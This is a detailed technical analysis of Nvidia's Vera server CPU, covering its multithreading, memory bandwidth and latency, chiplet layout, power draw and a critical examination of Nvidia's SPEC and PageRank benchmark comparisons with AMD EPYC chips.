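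The guide doesn't settle the question. Two busy threads would also each get about half the throughput if they shared the core freely. The dispatch limit of five looks more like a fixed cap, since it applies whenever two threads "are running", and a thread waiting for memory is presumably still running. But Righi wrote in the same email that the two threads "compete for shared execution and memory resources". That was a passing remark about scheduling, but it doesn't fit a core that keeps its threads fully separate.

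Nvidia also hasn't said how it divides the reorder buffer or the first- and second-level caches. A thread with only half the reorder buffer can't look as far ahead while it waits for memory, so programs that often miss the cache could lose a lot. If the threads share a cache freely, one can push out the other's data however strictly the core divides its pipes. (Vera can also partition the L3 cache, but that is a separate feature.)

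### Switching between one thread and two

In March, Nvidia said that users can choose "at runtime" between faster threads and more threads. This may only mean that an administrator can turn off the second threads of a running machine, which Linux already allows. But Righi mentioned that Vera has multiple SMT configurations, "not just SMT on/off". Nvidia hasn't listed them or explained how a core changes from one to another.

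This matters most when a fast main thread shares the core with a helper thread. If the helper is active 5% of the time and the main thread runs at 70% of its full speed during those periods, the main thread loses only 1.5% of its speed overall. But a helper that handles timers and network traffic wakes up often and briefly. If the core needed a few hundred cycles to redivide its resources each time, the main thread would lose more.

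### What the Linux tests found

Anyone with a Vera server could measure how much throughput the second threads add by running 88 copies of a program, one per core, with those threads off, then 176 copies with them on. If total throughput rose by a hypothetical 20%, each copy would run at 1.2 ÷ 2 = 60% of its earlier speed. The server would get more work done, but each job would take longer.

Nvidia's descriptions of Spatial Multithreading in its white paper and blog posts include no such comparison. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that Vera matches the performance of traditional SMT with less noise between threads, but gave no figures for either.

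The closest public measurements come from Righi's work on the Linux scheduler, which decides where each task runs. SMT was on in all of them, and only the placement of tasks changed. In May, Righi changed the scheduler to prefer cores with both threads idle, so that two tasks wouldn't share a core while another core was idle. On a calculation-heavy program with as many tasks as cores, throughput was 15–18% higher than with Linux's method for machines with equally fast cores, and about 60% higher than with its method for machines with unequal cores. Two tasks that share an Olympus core can evidently slow each other down a lot.

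Two tasks that woke at almost the same moment could still end up on one core, so on 30 June Righi also proposed making the scheduler always pick the same thread of an idle core, normally the first. Throughput rose by 23% in a matrix multiplication test with 88 threads. The change made no measurable difference in a web server test that kept all the hardware threads busy, as expected when no cores are idle.

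Three days later, Righi reported that much of the 23% might have another cause. With one task per core, the machine ran substantially faster when all the tasks were on their cores' first threads than when they were all on the second. The firmware, the built-in software that describes the hardware to Linux, listed both threads as equally fast. A core split into fixed, equal halves wouldn't produce this speed difference, and neither would a core that gives all its resources to whichever thread is active.

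Another kernel developer replied that IBM's Power7 processor had a similar asymmetry. A Power7 core could switch to its faster single-thread mode when only its first thread was busy, but stayed in a slower mode when the work was on a later thread. Olympus may do something similar, or the machine may have been configured to favor the first thread and use the second as a helper. Righi had not yet found the cause.

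On 6 July, Righi was still experimenting with a way to make Linux prefer the faster thread. Until Linux does this automatically, anyone who benchmarks Vera with one task per core should check which thread each task is on, because using the slower thread could make the chip look substantially slower than it is.

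## How does Vera keep 88 cores supplied with data?

In *NVIDIA Vera*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) explain that two busy threads on an Olympus core share its caches but split nearly everything else, and that a thread gets the whole core when the other is idle. The University of Bristol researchers tested an early Vera sample against Grace and two 96-core cloud processors, AMD's EPYC 9R45 and Intel's Xeon 6975P-C.

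When the data isn't in the core's own caches, the request has to leave the core and compete with requests from 87 others.

### From the core to memory

Suppose the loop from earlier needs an element of table B:

1. The core looks in its first-level data cache and then in its L2 cache.
2. If neither has the element, the request enters the Scalable Coherency Fabric, a mesh of links across the chip. Routers called Coherency Switch Nodes pass it to the part of the L3 cache that would hold that address.
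3. If the L3 cache doesn't have the element, a Memory Switch Node passes the request to one of eight memory controllers.
4. The memory sends back the block of data that contains the element, and the core keeps a copy in its caches.

The fabric also keeps the caches coherent, which means no core works with outdated data. If another core has just changed the element, the newest value may exist only in that core's cache, and the fabric has to fetch it from there.

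Nvidia says the fabric has a bisection bandwidth of 3.4 TB/s, which is the most data that can cross between the two halves of the chip each second. Grace's fabric managed 3.2 TB/s, according to xpu.pub, so bandwidth has grown by 6%, much less than the core count has.

Even so, memory traffic can't fill that capacity. If all the cores read evenly from all of Vera's memory, half the data, about 0.6 TB/s, would cross the middle. The remaining capacity can carry traffic between cores, the L3 cache and GPUs.

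xpu.pub estimates that the equivalent figure for the central die of an AMD EPYC is about 0.56 TB/s, a sixth of Vera's. By the same reasoning, this is still enough for AMD's memory traffic, because half of an EPYC's 0.6 TB/s is only 0.3. xpu.pub expects the gap to matter only in unusual programs that spend much of their time coordinating many threads.

The 88 L2 caches hold 176 MB in total, more than the 164 MB L3 cache. AMD uses smaller L2 caches and more L3, and according to xpu.pub the combined total is about the same for chips with similar core counts. But AMD divides its L3 cache between groups of cores, while a program on a single Vera core can use all 164 MB.

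Vera lets software reserve part of the L3 cache and of the memory bandwidth for each program, so that a busy program doesn't crowd out the others.

### One compute die and five others

Nvidia calls Vera's compute die monolithic because all 88 cores and the L3 cache are on one piece of silicon. The processor also uses chiplets for the memory controllers and the input and output circuits, according to an interview with Ian Finder, Nvidia's head of data center CPUs, that BEP Research quotes.

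Nvidia said at Hot Chips in August that Vera has six dies, ServeTheHome reported. All six sit on one interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them. Nvidia used several dies because it needed more silicon than a chip-making machine can print as one.

In March, ServeTheHome counted six dies by eye in a photograph: one compute die, four memory dies and one I/O die. It also found two spacers, which only fill gaps. The eight memory controllers presumably sit two to each memory die.

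Every request that misses the L3 cache must therefore leave the compute die, as on an EPYC, whose memory controllers are on the central I/O die. Traffic stays on Vera's compute die only when cores exchange data or use the L3 cache.

### Where the bandwidth comes from

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops. Manufacturers usually solder it in place, as Nvidia did with Grace. Vera instead has eight removable modules in a format called SOCAMM2. They sit close to the processor, and the short wires make it easier to run them at high speed.

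Each module can transfer 128 bits at a time, 9,600 million times a second. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes:

8 modules × 128 bits × 9,600 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 GB/s

Shared among 88 cores, this is 14 GB/s per core.

The AMD chip in Nvidia's comparison has a peak memory bandwidth of about 614 GB/s, from twelve 64-bit channels at 6,400 million transfers a second. Vera's connection to memory is 1.33 times as wide and 1.5 times as fast, which accounts for the whole doubling in peak bandwidth, so the monolithic die contributes nothing to it.

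AMD could therefore catch up without giving up chiplets. It has announced 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth for its next generation of EPYC, called Venice, 30% more than Vera. It also plans a 2027 version, Verano, that supports LPDDR5X.

### How much bandwidth the cores get

No program reaches the theoretical peak memory bandwidth. Moore and colleagues measured bandwidth with STREAM, a benchmark that does simple arithmetic on arrays much too large for the caches. The table below compares their results with those in Nvidia's white paper. Nvidia published only bandwidth per core, so its totals here are the per-core figures multiplied by the number of cores.

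| Processor | Measured by | Cores | Total, GB/s | Per core, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Nvidia | 88 | 1,118 | 12.7 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | Nvidia | 128 | 397 | 3.1 |
| Vera | Moore and colleagues | 88 | 1,088 | 12.4 |
| Grace | Moore and colleagues | 72 | 449 | 6.2 |
| AMD EPYC 9R45 | Moore and colleagues | 96 | 332 | 3.5 |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | Moore and colleagues | 96 | 553 | 5.8 |

The two results for Vera agree well, at 91% and 89% of its peak. Nvidia also reported in May that Phoronix had measured 90%.

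Nvidia's comparison with AMD is weaker. The white paper's text refers only to a "competing x86 CPU", which ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* (2026) identifies as the 128-core EPYC 9755. Nvidia claims more than four times the bandwidth per core, which matches its figures (12.7 ÷ 3.1 = 4.1). But it also claims "more than 3x" the total bandwidth, and its own figures give only 2.8. Even with the most favorable rounding, the ratio would be below 2.9.

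Nvidia's June datasheet gave lower ratios, with twice the total bandwidth and three times the bandwidth per core of an unnamed x86 chip. These fit a 128-core rival, because 2 × 128 ÷ 88 is 2.9. If the rival was the EPYC 9755 both times, Nvidia's result for it fell from about 560 GB/s to 397 GB/s, or from 91% of the chip's peak to 65%. The white paper's text doesn't explain the change, which could come from a different test or memory setup.

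Moore and colleagues found that Vera led their AMD chip by a factor of 3.3, so a lead of more than three times is possible. However, their chip was a different EPYC in an Amazon cloud server, and they could not calculate its theoretical peak because they did not know its memory configuration. Vera's lead over the Intel chip was 1.97 times.

ServeTheHome objects to the per-core comparison because AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755 divides its bandwidth among 45% more cores than Vera has. It suggests the 96-core EPYC 9655 as a closer match. With the same total of 397 GB/s, that chip would have 4.1 GB/s per core, and Vera's lead would shrink from 4.1 times to 3.1 times. Nvidia's choice of chip exaggerates the difference in per-core memory bandwidth, but anyone who keeps all 128 cores of the EPYC 9755 busy does get the lower figure.

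A Vera core can use far more than its equal share of memory bandwidth when the others use little, up to 80 GB/s according to TechSpot. This is consistent with Moore and colleagues' results, in which 12 active Vera cores reached 726 GB/s, or about 60 GB/s each. The AMD chip reached about 324 GB/s with 12 active cores, one in each of its core groups, and activating the other 84 added almost nothing.

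Tom's Hardware has also tested a Vera server, and Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that it had a "massive memory bandwidth lead" over a server with two Intel Xeon 6 processors.

### How long a request takes

Bandwidth is how much data arrives each second, and latency is how long one request takes. Latency rises when the memory is close to its maximum bandwidth, because requests start to queue. Nvidia claims that Vera's peak latency under load is up to 40% lower than its rival's.

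Moore and colleagues measured latency with only one request waiting at a time, by making each load depend on the result of the previous one. With more than 512 MB of data, far too much to fit in any of the caches, Vera had the highest latency of the four chips.

Both results can be right because a single memory request takes longer on Vera, but Vera can handle many more requests before they start to queue. A server full of busy sandboxes should benefit, while one program following pointers through a large database on an otherwise idle machine could wait longer for data than it would on an EPYC.

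Vera had the lowest latency of the four with up to 128 MB of data. Its caches are slower than this result suggests, because the test repeated the same sequence of addresses and one of Vera's prefetchers can learn such a sequence. The researchers couldn't turn the prefetcher off to measure the caches' true latency. Real programs that repeat their access patterns, such as some physics simulations, could still benefit from the prefetcher.

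### Messages between cores

Threads that work on the same data often have to pass it from one core to another. Nvidia claims that Vera does this with up to 50% lower latency than AMD's EPYC 9755, and published a map of the latency between every pair of cores. Tom's Hardware noticed that in Nvidia's results the EPYC is slightly faster when both cores are in the same cluster, a group of cores with its own L3 cache.

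Moore and colleagues found the same pattern on an AMD chip with clusters of eight cores. In their test, one core writes to a block of data and another reads it.

| Processor | Latency between cores |
|---|---|
| AMD, same cluster | about 27 ns |
| AMD, different clusters | 130–244 ns |
| Intel, same compute die | 45–61 ns |
| Intel, different compute dies | about 14 ns more for each die boundary crossed |
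| Vera, slowest pair | 77 ns |

Even Vera's slowest pair of cores is about 40% faster than AMD's fastest pair in different clusters, so Nvidia's claim of up to 50% is believable. Most pairs of cores on a large EPYC are in different clusters. On the 128-core chip, each core shares its cluster with only 7 of the other 127.

Vera's advantage appears when a job needs more than eight cores, or when the operating system scatters a small job across an AMD chip. ServeTheHome points out that agents usually run in sandboxes of one to four cores, and that mainstream operating systems keep such a job within one AMD cluster.

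The advantage reverses for jobs that need more than 88 cores. A 128-core job fits on one EPYC 9755, but on Vera it needs 40 cores from a second processor. ServeTheHome expects latency between the two processors to be much higher than within one.

### The 32 NUMA domains

Operating systems can divide a server into NUMA domains, each a group of cores and the memory they can access faster than memory elsewhere in the machine. To benefit fully, a programmer has to choose a domain for each piece of data and keep the threads that use it nearby. Chips and Cheese's *Evaluating Uniform Memory Access Mode on AMD’s Turin ft. Verda (formerly DataCrunch.io)* adds that a program tied to one domain can use only that domain's cores, bandwidth and memory.

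Nvidia says in its white paper that a large two-processor x86 server can have "as many as 32 NUMA domains", whereas a server with two Vera chips has two. Cozma and Lam reply that users can configure the number of domains on x86, and that Nvidia presents it as an "unavoidable 32-node maze".

They are right that the number of domains is a setting. AMD (2019) described options for one, two or four domains per processor on an earlier generation of EPYC, and the option for one worked with any arrangement of compute dies. Even four per processor would give a two-processor server only eight domains. To reach 32, an owner has to make each L3 cache a separate domain. The EPYC 9755 has 16 clusters of eight cores, so two chips have 32 clusters, which is probably how Nvidia arrived at its number.

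Moore and colleagues' AMD machine had one domain and their Intel machine had three. AMD also has a mode that spreads memory accesses evenly over both processors in a two-processor server, so the whole server has one domain, while a pair of Veras has two.

However, changing the setting doesn't move the cores closer together. Moore and colleagues' AMD machine had only one domain, but they still had to spread threads carefully across its clusters to get good bandwidth from a few cores. On Vera, it made no difference which cores they used. Nvidia is right that Vera needs less tuning, but the 32 domains are a poor measure of the difference.

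### What chiplets offer in return

The maximum size of a compute die limits how many cores Nvidia can put on it. Chipmakers can exceed that limit by joining several dies. AMD lists 192 cores for its EPYC 9965 and 128 for Intel's Xeon 6980P, compared with Vera's 88. xpu.pub concludes that Vera is not an option for cloud companies that want to fit as many virtual machines as possible on each processor.

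Small dies are also cheaper to make. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

*e*^(−area × defects per unit of area)

At a hypothetical rate of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 92% of dies with an area of 0.8 cm² would have no defects, but only 45% of dies ten times as large would. The real difference in cost is smaller, because a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

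Nvidia accepts part of this argument. In a presentation that HotHardware covered, it said that chiplets maximize core density and manufacturing efficiency, but called the extra data movement a "chiplet tax". Nvidia also saves money by using chiplets for memory controllers and I/O circuits, which gain little from the most expensive silicon. According to xpu.pub, the added latency is unlikely to slow most applications much.

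### Three figures for memory power

Nvidia's use of LPDDR5X saves power as well as raising bandwidth, but three different figures are in circulation for what the memory draws:

- **Less than 30 watts:** Nvidia gave this figure in May for the single-processor system that Phoronix tested.
- **30 to 40 watts:** the white paper's text on GamesBeat has this range for a full set of modules, depending on their capacity.
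- **About 50 watts:** Cozma and Lam attribute this figure to Nvidia, also for a full set, but don't give the capacity.

The first two figures are compatible if Phoronix's system had smaller modules or was not using its full bandwidth. The third conflicts with the second, and Tom's Hardware also took the figure of 30 to 40 watts from the white paper.

Nvidia says Grace's memory delivers up to 500 GB/s for about 16 watts. At the same energy per byte, Vera's 1,229 GB/s would take roughly 39 watts, near the top of the white paper's range. Nvidia would have to cut the energy per byte by about a quarter to stay under 30 watts at full bandwidth.

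All three figures are well below the 100 watts or more that Nvidia gives for ordinary DDR5 memory in large servers. Nvidia says MRDIMMs, which are faster modules that use more power, draw over 200 watts in a fully equipped system. These are Nvidia's numbers for its rivals' memory, and they depend heavily on the number and type of modules.

Cozma and Lam note that conventional modules come in higher capacities and are easier to replace, but use more power and take up more space on the circuit board. Vera's modules provide at most 1.5 TB per processor. Owners who need more can attach slower memory through CXL, a standard that runs over the same connections as PCIe.

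### Links to other chips

The fabric connects to GPUs through NVLink-C2C, which carries up to 1.8 TB/s across both directions combined. A Rubin GPU can therefore read from Vera's memory at up to 900 GB/s, about three-quarters of the memory's bandwidth. A 16-lane PCIe 6 connection carries at most 128 GB/s each way, about a seventh as much.

In a server with two Vera chips, NVLink-C2C joins the processors instead. Together they have 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but each can read the other's memory at no more than 900 GB/s. As in any two-processor server, data that a program uses often should therefore stay in the memory of the processor running its threads.

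Network cards and storage drives connect through PCIe. Nvidia's datasheet lists 88 PCIe lanes for Vera in CPU-only servers and 96 in Vera Rubin systems, which is why articles give different numbers.

Vera also supports confidential computing, which Grace did not. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's data with a separate key, so that neither other customers on the same server nor the company that runs it can read the data while a program is using it. Nvidia extends this protection over NVLink-C2C to a second processor and to GPUs. Without this extension, data protected in the CPU's memory could be exposed on its way to the GPU.

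## What do Nvidia's own performance figures show?

The most complete test in Nvidia's white paper compares a server with two Vera chips to one with two AMD EPYC 9755 chips. The Vera server's total throughput was 3% higher. Nvidia's charts of the same test divide each server's result by its number of cores. By that measure, Vera is up to 1.8 times as fast, the best result from four selected programs.

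### How SPEC scores work

SPEC (2026), a nonprofit that sets standards for measuring computers, released the SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarks in May. The suite has 52 test programs, up from 43 in the previous version, and most come from real applications. Testers compile the programs themselves, so a score depends on the compiler as well as the processor and memory.

Nvidia ran one of the four suites, SPECrate Integer. Its 14 programs include a database, a chess engine and several programming tools. The tester starts many copies of a program at once and measures how long they take. SPEC defines the score as

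score = number of copies × (time on a reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine)

The reference machine is a Lenovo server with an older Arm chip, and it runs a single copy of each test. Vera finished 352 copies of the Python test in 136 seconds and scored 1,240, so the reference machine must take about 479 seconds to run one copy. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14 results, which is the fourteenth root of their product. Vera's 14 published scores give the same overall score that Nvidia reports, 925.

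A rate score measures how much work a busy machine completes, so adding cores usually raises it. A single-thread score measures how fast one copy of the benchmark runs when the rest of the machine is idle. That copy has the shared cache and memory bandwidth to itself, and its core can often run at a higher clock rate. ServeTheHome gets single-thread scores by running SPECrate with one copy.

Nvidia's charts use loaded per-core performance, which is the rate score of a busy machine divided by its number of cores. (SPEC also has "speed" scores, but those programs can use many threads, so they aren't single-thread scores either.)

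### Three percent per server, 50% per core

Nvidia ran one copy on each hardware thread of both servers. The table uses the totals from the white paper's appendix, which GamesBeat reproduces.

| | Two Vera chips | Two EPYC 9755 chips | Vera ÷ EPYC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 176 | 256 | 0.69 |
| Copies | 352 | 512 | 0.69 |
| Estimated score | 925 | 898 | 1.03 |
| Score per core | 5.26 | 3.51 | 1.50 |

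Almost all of the per-core lead comes from the difference in core counts. A customer who replaced the AMD server with the Vera one would get only 3% more work done, but the AMD server has 1.45 times as many cores, so each Olympus core did about 50% more work than each AMD core (1.03 × 1.45 ≈ 1.5).

When Tom's Hardware asked about this measure, Nvidia said that many agents run at the same time but each agent's steps happen in sequence, so what matters is how fast each core stays when all the others are busy. This is reasonable for an operator who gives each sandbox its own core, but total performance is the better guide for a company that wants the most work from each server.

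In a blog post, Nvidia calls the measure "single-thread performance under full socket load", which is misleading because each core ran two copies of the benchmark, so its score includes any gain from the second thread. ServeTheHome found that the second thread adds 32–33% on AMD's Zen 5 cores. Without that gain, an EPYC core would score about 2.65 instead of 3.51, if the clock rate stayed the same.

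Nvidia hasn't published the same figure for Olympus. Vera's lead with one copy per core would be about 1.65 times if Olympus's second thread added 20%, and about 1.42 times if it added 40%.

### Four programs out of 14

Nvidia describes the programs behind its "up to 1.8x" as Python execution, code compilation and static analysis. TechSpot names one of them, 714.cpython_r. Only four programs in the suite fit Nvidia's description:

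| Program | What it does | Vera's score |
|---|---|---|
| 714.cpython_r | Runs Python code | 1,240 |
| 721.gcc_r | Compiles C code | 817 |
| 723.llvm_r | Compiles C and C++ code | 909 |
| 727.cppcheck_r | Looks for errors in C and C++ code without running it | 890 |

ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia's lead is largest on these four programs. The geometric mean of Vera's scores on them is 951, only slightly above its overall 925, so the larger lead is mainly because the EPYC did worse on them than on the rest of the suite.

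Vera's largest lead is much smaller for a whole server, because the Vera server has 176 cores and the AMD server has 256. Multiplying the best per-core result, 1.8, by 176 ÷ 256 gives 1.24, so the Vera server did at most 24% more work than the AMD server on any of the four tests.

xpu.pub calls the comparison cherry-picked and puts Vera's lead on the coding programs at 1.7 times. If that is the average for all four, Vera's average lead per core on the other ten must be about 1.42 times to give 1.50 overall. For whole servers, that works out to 0.98, so AMD's server would be slightly ahead on the ten programs that Nvidia left out.

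Cozma and Lam object that Nvidia relabeled four ordinary SPEC programs as "agentic benchmarks". None of the four includes a model, a network request or a wait for another program. Nvidia concedes in its white paper that SPEC CPU 2026 is not an agentic suite, but calls it a reasonable stand-in for some of the work. Nvidia had a sensible reason to choose these four programs, since coding agents spend time compiling and checking code.

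Two other programs in the suite are closer to chip design. Vera scored 823 on 729.abc_r, which simplifies and formally checks logic circuits, and 815 on 734.vpr_r, which arranges a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The appendix gives no AMD scores for individual programs, and Tom's Hardware could not work them out from what Nvidia published.

### How fair was the test?

Nvidia set up much of the test fairly. It compiled the programs for both servers with the free compiler GCC 15.2 and the same optimization settings. AMD's server had a full set of 24 memory modules running at the top memory speed the chip supports, and each copy of a program had about as much memory as on Vera. Tom's Hardware considers AMD's total score of 898 reasonable, although other testers have published higher scores for the same chip.

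One compiler setting may have lowered AMD's results. According to the appendix, Nvidia used GCC's "-mcpu" option on both servers and named the processor each time. On Arm, this option lets the compiler use all the instructions that the processor supports. On x86, it is an outdated name for "-mtune", which adjusts code to suit a processor but does not allow newer instructions, as "-march" does. If Nvidia used exactly the option it lists, GCC could not use Zen 5's wide vector instructions. But Nvidia may have described its settings loosely.

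Nvidia labels both scores as estimates, but it did run the programs on real machines. SPEC requires that customers be able to buy a tested system within three months of publication, and Nvidia's reference system didn't meet this rule. The label also makes the scores harder to check. Any SPEC member can request the complete run files for a regular published result, but not for results clearly marked as estimates.

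The test also doesn't show how much energy the chips used. ServeTheHome lists the EPYC 9755 at 500 watts, while Vera's power limit can be set from 250 to 450 watts, and the appendix doesn't give the setting Nvidia used. SPEC has its own energy scores but doesn't allow estimated ones, because power use varies from chip to chip.

Nvidia hasn't published results for SPEC's floating-point suites, which contain mostly scientific and engineering programs. Tom's Hardware presumes Nvidia left them out because it was concentrating on integer programs that it considers important for agents. In the floating-point suites, AMD could do better on programs that use Zen 5's wide vector units, and Vera could do better on programs that depend on memory bandwidth.

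### A many-core rival

The EPYC 9755 is a poor choice for testing per-core speed. ServeTheHome points out that AMD designed it for balanced performance, with 128 cores and a maximum clock rate of 4.1 GHz. AMD also sells chips with names ending in F that reach 5.0 GHz, and chips with up to 192 cores for total throughput.

Loaded per-core performance favors chips with fewer cores, because each core gets a larger share of the power and memory bandwidth. The owner of a 9755 could raise its per-core score by leaving half the cores idle. In a follow-up post in August, NVIDIA objected that this wastes the memory bought for the idle cores, perhaps 8 GB each. But a customer who buys a chip with fewer cores avoids this waste.

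Vera would probably still lead the 96-core EPYC 9655 per core. A server with two of those EPYC chips would need to score about 1,009 to match Vera per core. If it scored no higher than the 128-core EPYCs in Nvidia's figures did with the same compiler, Vera's per-core score would be at least 1.12 times as high.

The 64-core EPYC 9575F is a harder test. Two of them would need a score of 673, so each core would have to do 1.5 times the work of a 9755 core. ServeTheHome added about 20% to AMD's results to allow for the F chips' higher clock rate, and found Vera still ahead on every program. However, it treated Nvidia's per-core figures as single-threaded results. On a fully loaded chip, the 9575F's cores would also benefit from twice as much memory bandwidth each, so 20% may be too small an allowance.

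### The effect of the compiler

The 9755 scores higher with AMD's own compiler. ServeTheHome found official results above 1,000 for servers with two 9755s, at least 11% more than Nvidia's result for the same chips with GCC. Servers with AMD's denser chips scored above 1,200. The table compares Vera's 925 with each result, assuming the denser chips have 192 cores each.

| AMD chips | Compiler | Score | Vera's ratio per server | Vera's ratio per core |
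|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9755s | GCC | 898 | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Two EPYC 9755s | AMD's | over 1,000 | under 0.93 | under 1.35 |
| Two 192-core EPYCs | AMD's | over 1,200 | under 0.77 | under 1.68 |

The last two rows are unfair to Vera, because AMD tuned its compiler for its own processors while Nvidia used a general one. Using GCC for both companies' chips compares the hardware more fairly, and it suits customers who compile with GCC. Nvidia hasn't published a comparison in which each company used its best compiler, which would show what the chips can do after tuning.

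Vera may gain a lot from tuning. In November, Nvidia claimed gains of up to 39% for software adapted to the Olympus core, Shilov reported from the SC26 supercomputing conference. Vera would need only 8% more than its July result to reach a score of 1,000.

The kind of tuning determines how much of the 39% could carry over to SPEC. SPEC lets testers choose the compiler and its settings but almost never lets them change a program's source code. Vera's score could therefore rise with a better compiler but not with hand-rewritten programs. Raising 925 by the full 39% would give 1,286, but that would apply a best case to all 14 programs. Comparing that figure with AMD's result from GCC would also be unfair.

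### The newer AMD generation

AMD launched the 9755 in 2024, two years before Vera. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia published its white paper just before an AMD event where the site expected details of AMD's next generation, Venice. It adds that companies often time announcements so they can still compare their products with a rival's outgoing one.

In its August post, Nvidia compared Vera with Venice on its four programs and claimed up to 1.5 times the performance per core. Nvidia had not tested Venice. It estimated Venice's score on each program from an overall score of 2,070 for Venice and its own measurements of Venice's predecessor. This assumes that AMD improved performance on every program by the same proportion. If Venice is much better than its predecessor at running Python but only slightly better at compressing data, the estimates would not reflect that difference.

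The post doesn't give the number of cores behind the 2,070 score, but it can be estimated from Nvidia's ratios. Vera's best lead fell from 1.8 times over the older core to 1.5 times over Venice, so Nvidia must have credited each Venice core with about 1.2 times the older core's performance, or a score of roughly 4.2. Dividing 2,070 by 4.2 gives about 490 cores. Allowing for rounding, this fits two of the 256-core chips that AMD has announced. If so, Vera's overall performance per core is about 1.3 times that of Venice, but the Venice server does more than twice as much work in total.

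### Instructions per cycle

An Nvidia slide that HotHardware covered claimed "2X performance" but did not name a rival. When HotHardware asked, Nvidia said the comparison was with current x86 server processors. The white paper claims up to 1.9 times the IPC of the x86 rival on the four coding programs in a fully loaded system. It also claims 1.5 times the IPC of Grace, but does not name the programs used for that comparison.

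Speed depends on clock rate and instruction count as well as IPC, so Vera's IPC and per-core results together give a rough idea of its clock rate. If the best results of 1.9 and 1.8 came from the same program, then

1.8 = 1.9 × (clock ratio ÷ instruction ratio)

and the part in brackets is about 0.95. Vera might have run at the same clock rate as the EPYC and needed 5% more instructions, or it might have needed the same number at a clock rate 5% lower. In either case, its lead came from higher IPC, as Nvidia says. But AMD's faster-clocked chips use the same core design as the 9755, so Vera would keep much of its lead in IPC against them and still lose some of its lead in speed.

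### What the hardware counters measured

Nvidia used hardware counters, which record events such as branches and cache misses, to explain Vera's higher IPC, and published four ratios between Vera and the EPYC. Any event that is equally common per instruction on both chips will happen 1.9 times as often per cycle on the chip with 1.9 times the IPC:

events per cycle = events per instruction × IPC

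The last column shows each ratio divided by 1.9 to remove the effect of IPC. Because 1.9 is Vera's largest IPC lead, these values are minimums, provided that Nvidia measured all the ratios on the same four programs.

| Event | Vera's lead per cycle | Vera's lead per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Branch predictions | up to 2.3× | 1.2× |
| Instruction-fetch operations | up to 2.4× | 1.3× |
| Taken branches | up to 3.5× | 1.8× |
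| Back-end operations | up to 4.3× | 2.3× |

The counters behind the last two rows probably record different events on the two chips. A program takes roughly the same branches whichever processor runs it. Compiling it for Arm can change the number somewhat, but 80% more branches per instruction would be extraordinary. One chip's counters might include branches that the core fetched after a wrong prediction and later discarded, while the other's include only completed branches.

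The table supports Cozma and Lam's objection that Nvidia never defined the ratios. The white paper's text doesn't name the hardware events, and Nvidia's August post doesn't repeat or define the ratios. However, Nvidia put the tools for its memory tests on GitHub, so anyone with both machines can rerun those tests.

Cozma and Lam also object that Nvidia treats the ratios as proof of why Vera is faster. Even clearly defined ratios would not prove this, because a core with high IPC completes more branches and more operations per cycle whatever the reason for its speed. Nvidia could measure how much the neural branch predictor contributes by running the same program on the same Vera chip with the predictor on and off. The number of wrong predictions per thousand instructions would also help. Nvidia claims an advantage over AMD on this measure too, but gives no figure in its text.

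### PageRank and ClickHouse

Nvidia also tested two workloads outside SPEC. One was PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages and which repeatedly follows links through a large graph. Vera was 2.6 times as fast as the EPYC on this test, which Nvidia attributes to the graph prefetcher, along with memory bandwidth and the on-chip network.

Memory bandwidth alone could explain a lead of this size. In Nvidia's tests, Vera had 2.8 times the EPYC's total memory bandwidth, so a program limited only by bandwidth could run up to 2.8 times as fast even without a graph prefetcher. The PageRank result therefore doesn't show whether the prefetcher helped.

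A second PageRank chart compares each chip with its own single-core speed. With 32 cores, Vera was 29.3 times as fast as with one, or 92% of perfect scaling. The EPYC was only a little more than 10 times as fast. The gap may depend on which EPYC cores Nvidia used. Thirty-two cores could fill four of the chip's 16 clusters or be spread over all of them, and the University of Bristol researchers found that spreading threads out greatly affects memory bandwidth on a similar chip. Nvidia doesn't say in the white paper's text how it placed the threads. The chart also stops at 32 cores, a quarter of the EPYC's total.

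Vera's lead was much smaller, at 1.2 times, on ClickHouse, a database for analyzing large tables. xpu.pub lists ClickHouse among the memory-bound programs that should suit Vera best, but Vera should have won by far more if memory bandwidth had been the main limit in Nvidia's test. The queries may have depended more on computation, or much of their data may have fit in the caches.

Nvidia doesn't say whether the 1.2 figure compares whole processors or individual cores. A chart title refers to throughput, which suggests whole processors. In that case, Vera would be about 1.75 times as fast as the EPYC per core. If Nvidia instead divided by the number of cores, as it did for SPEC, the EPYC would be about 20% faster overall.

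## What have reviewers and rivals measured?

The first results for Vera from outside Nvidia came out on 26 May 2026, almost two months before the white paper. Michael Larabel, founder of the Linux hardware site Phoronix, spent a day testing the chip at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. On average, Vera was 10% faster than the EPYC 9575F, a 64-core AMD chip with a high clock rate. Vera also led AMD's and Intel's current chips in most later tests, but AMD's next generation, Venice, is a stronger rival. In November, Tom's Hardware concluded that one Venice model "outclasses" Vera.

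### One day in Santa Clara

The test machine in Larabel's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (2026) had one Vera chip with a 450-watt power limit. It ran Ubuntu 24.04 with a modified Linux kernel and the GCC 16.1 compiler. The benchmark programs compiled code, encoded video, compressed files, and ran Python, Java and databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*.

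Cozma and Lam report Vera's lead over three other processors in the geometric mean of all the tests. The last column shows what each lead would be per core if every program had kept every core busy.

| Compared with | Cores | Vera's lead per processor | Vera's lead per core, if all cores were busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 64 | 1.10× | 0.80× |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 1.55× | 2.25× |
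| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 1.63× | 1.33× |

Vera's 10% lead over the 9575F looks unimpressive because Vera has 24 more cores. With all cores busy, each Olympus core would have done 80% of the work of an AMD core.

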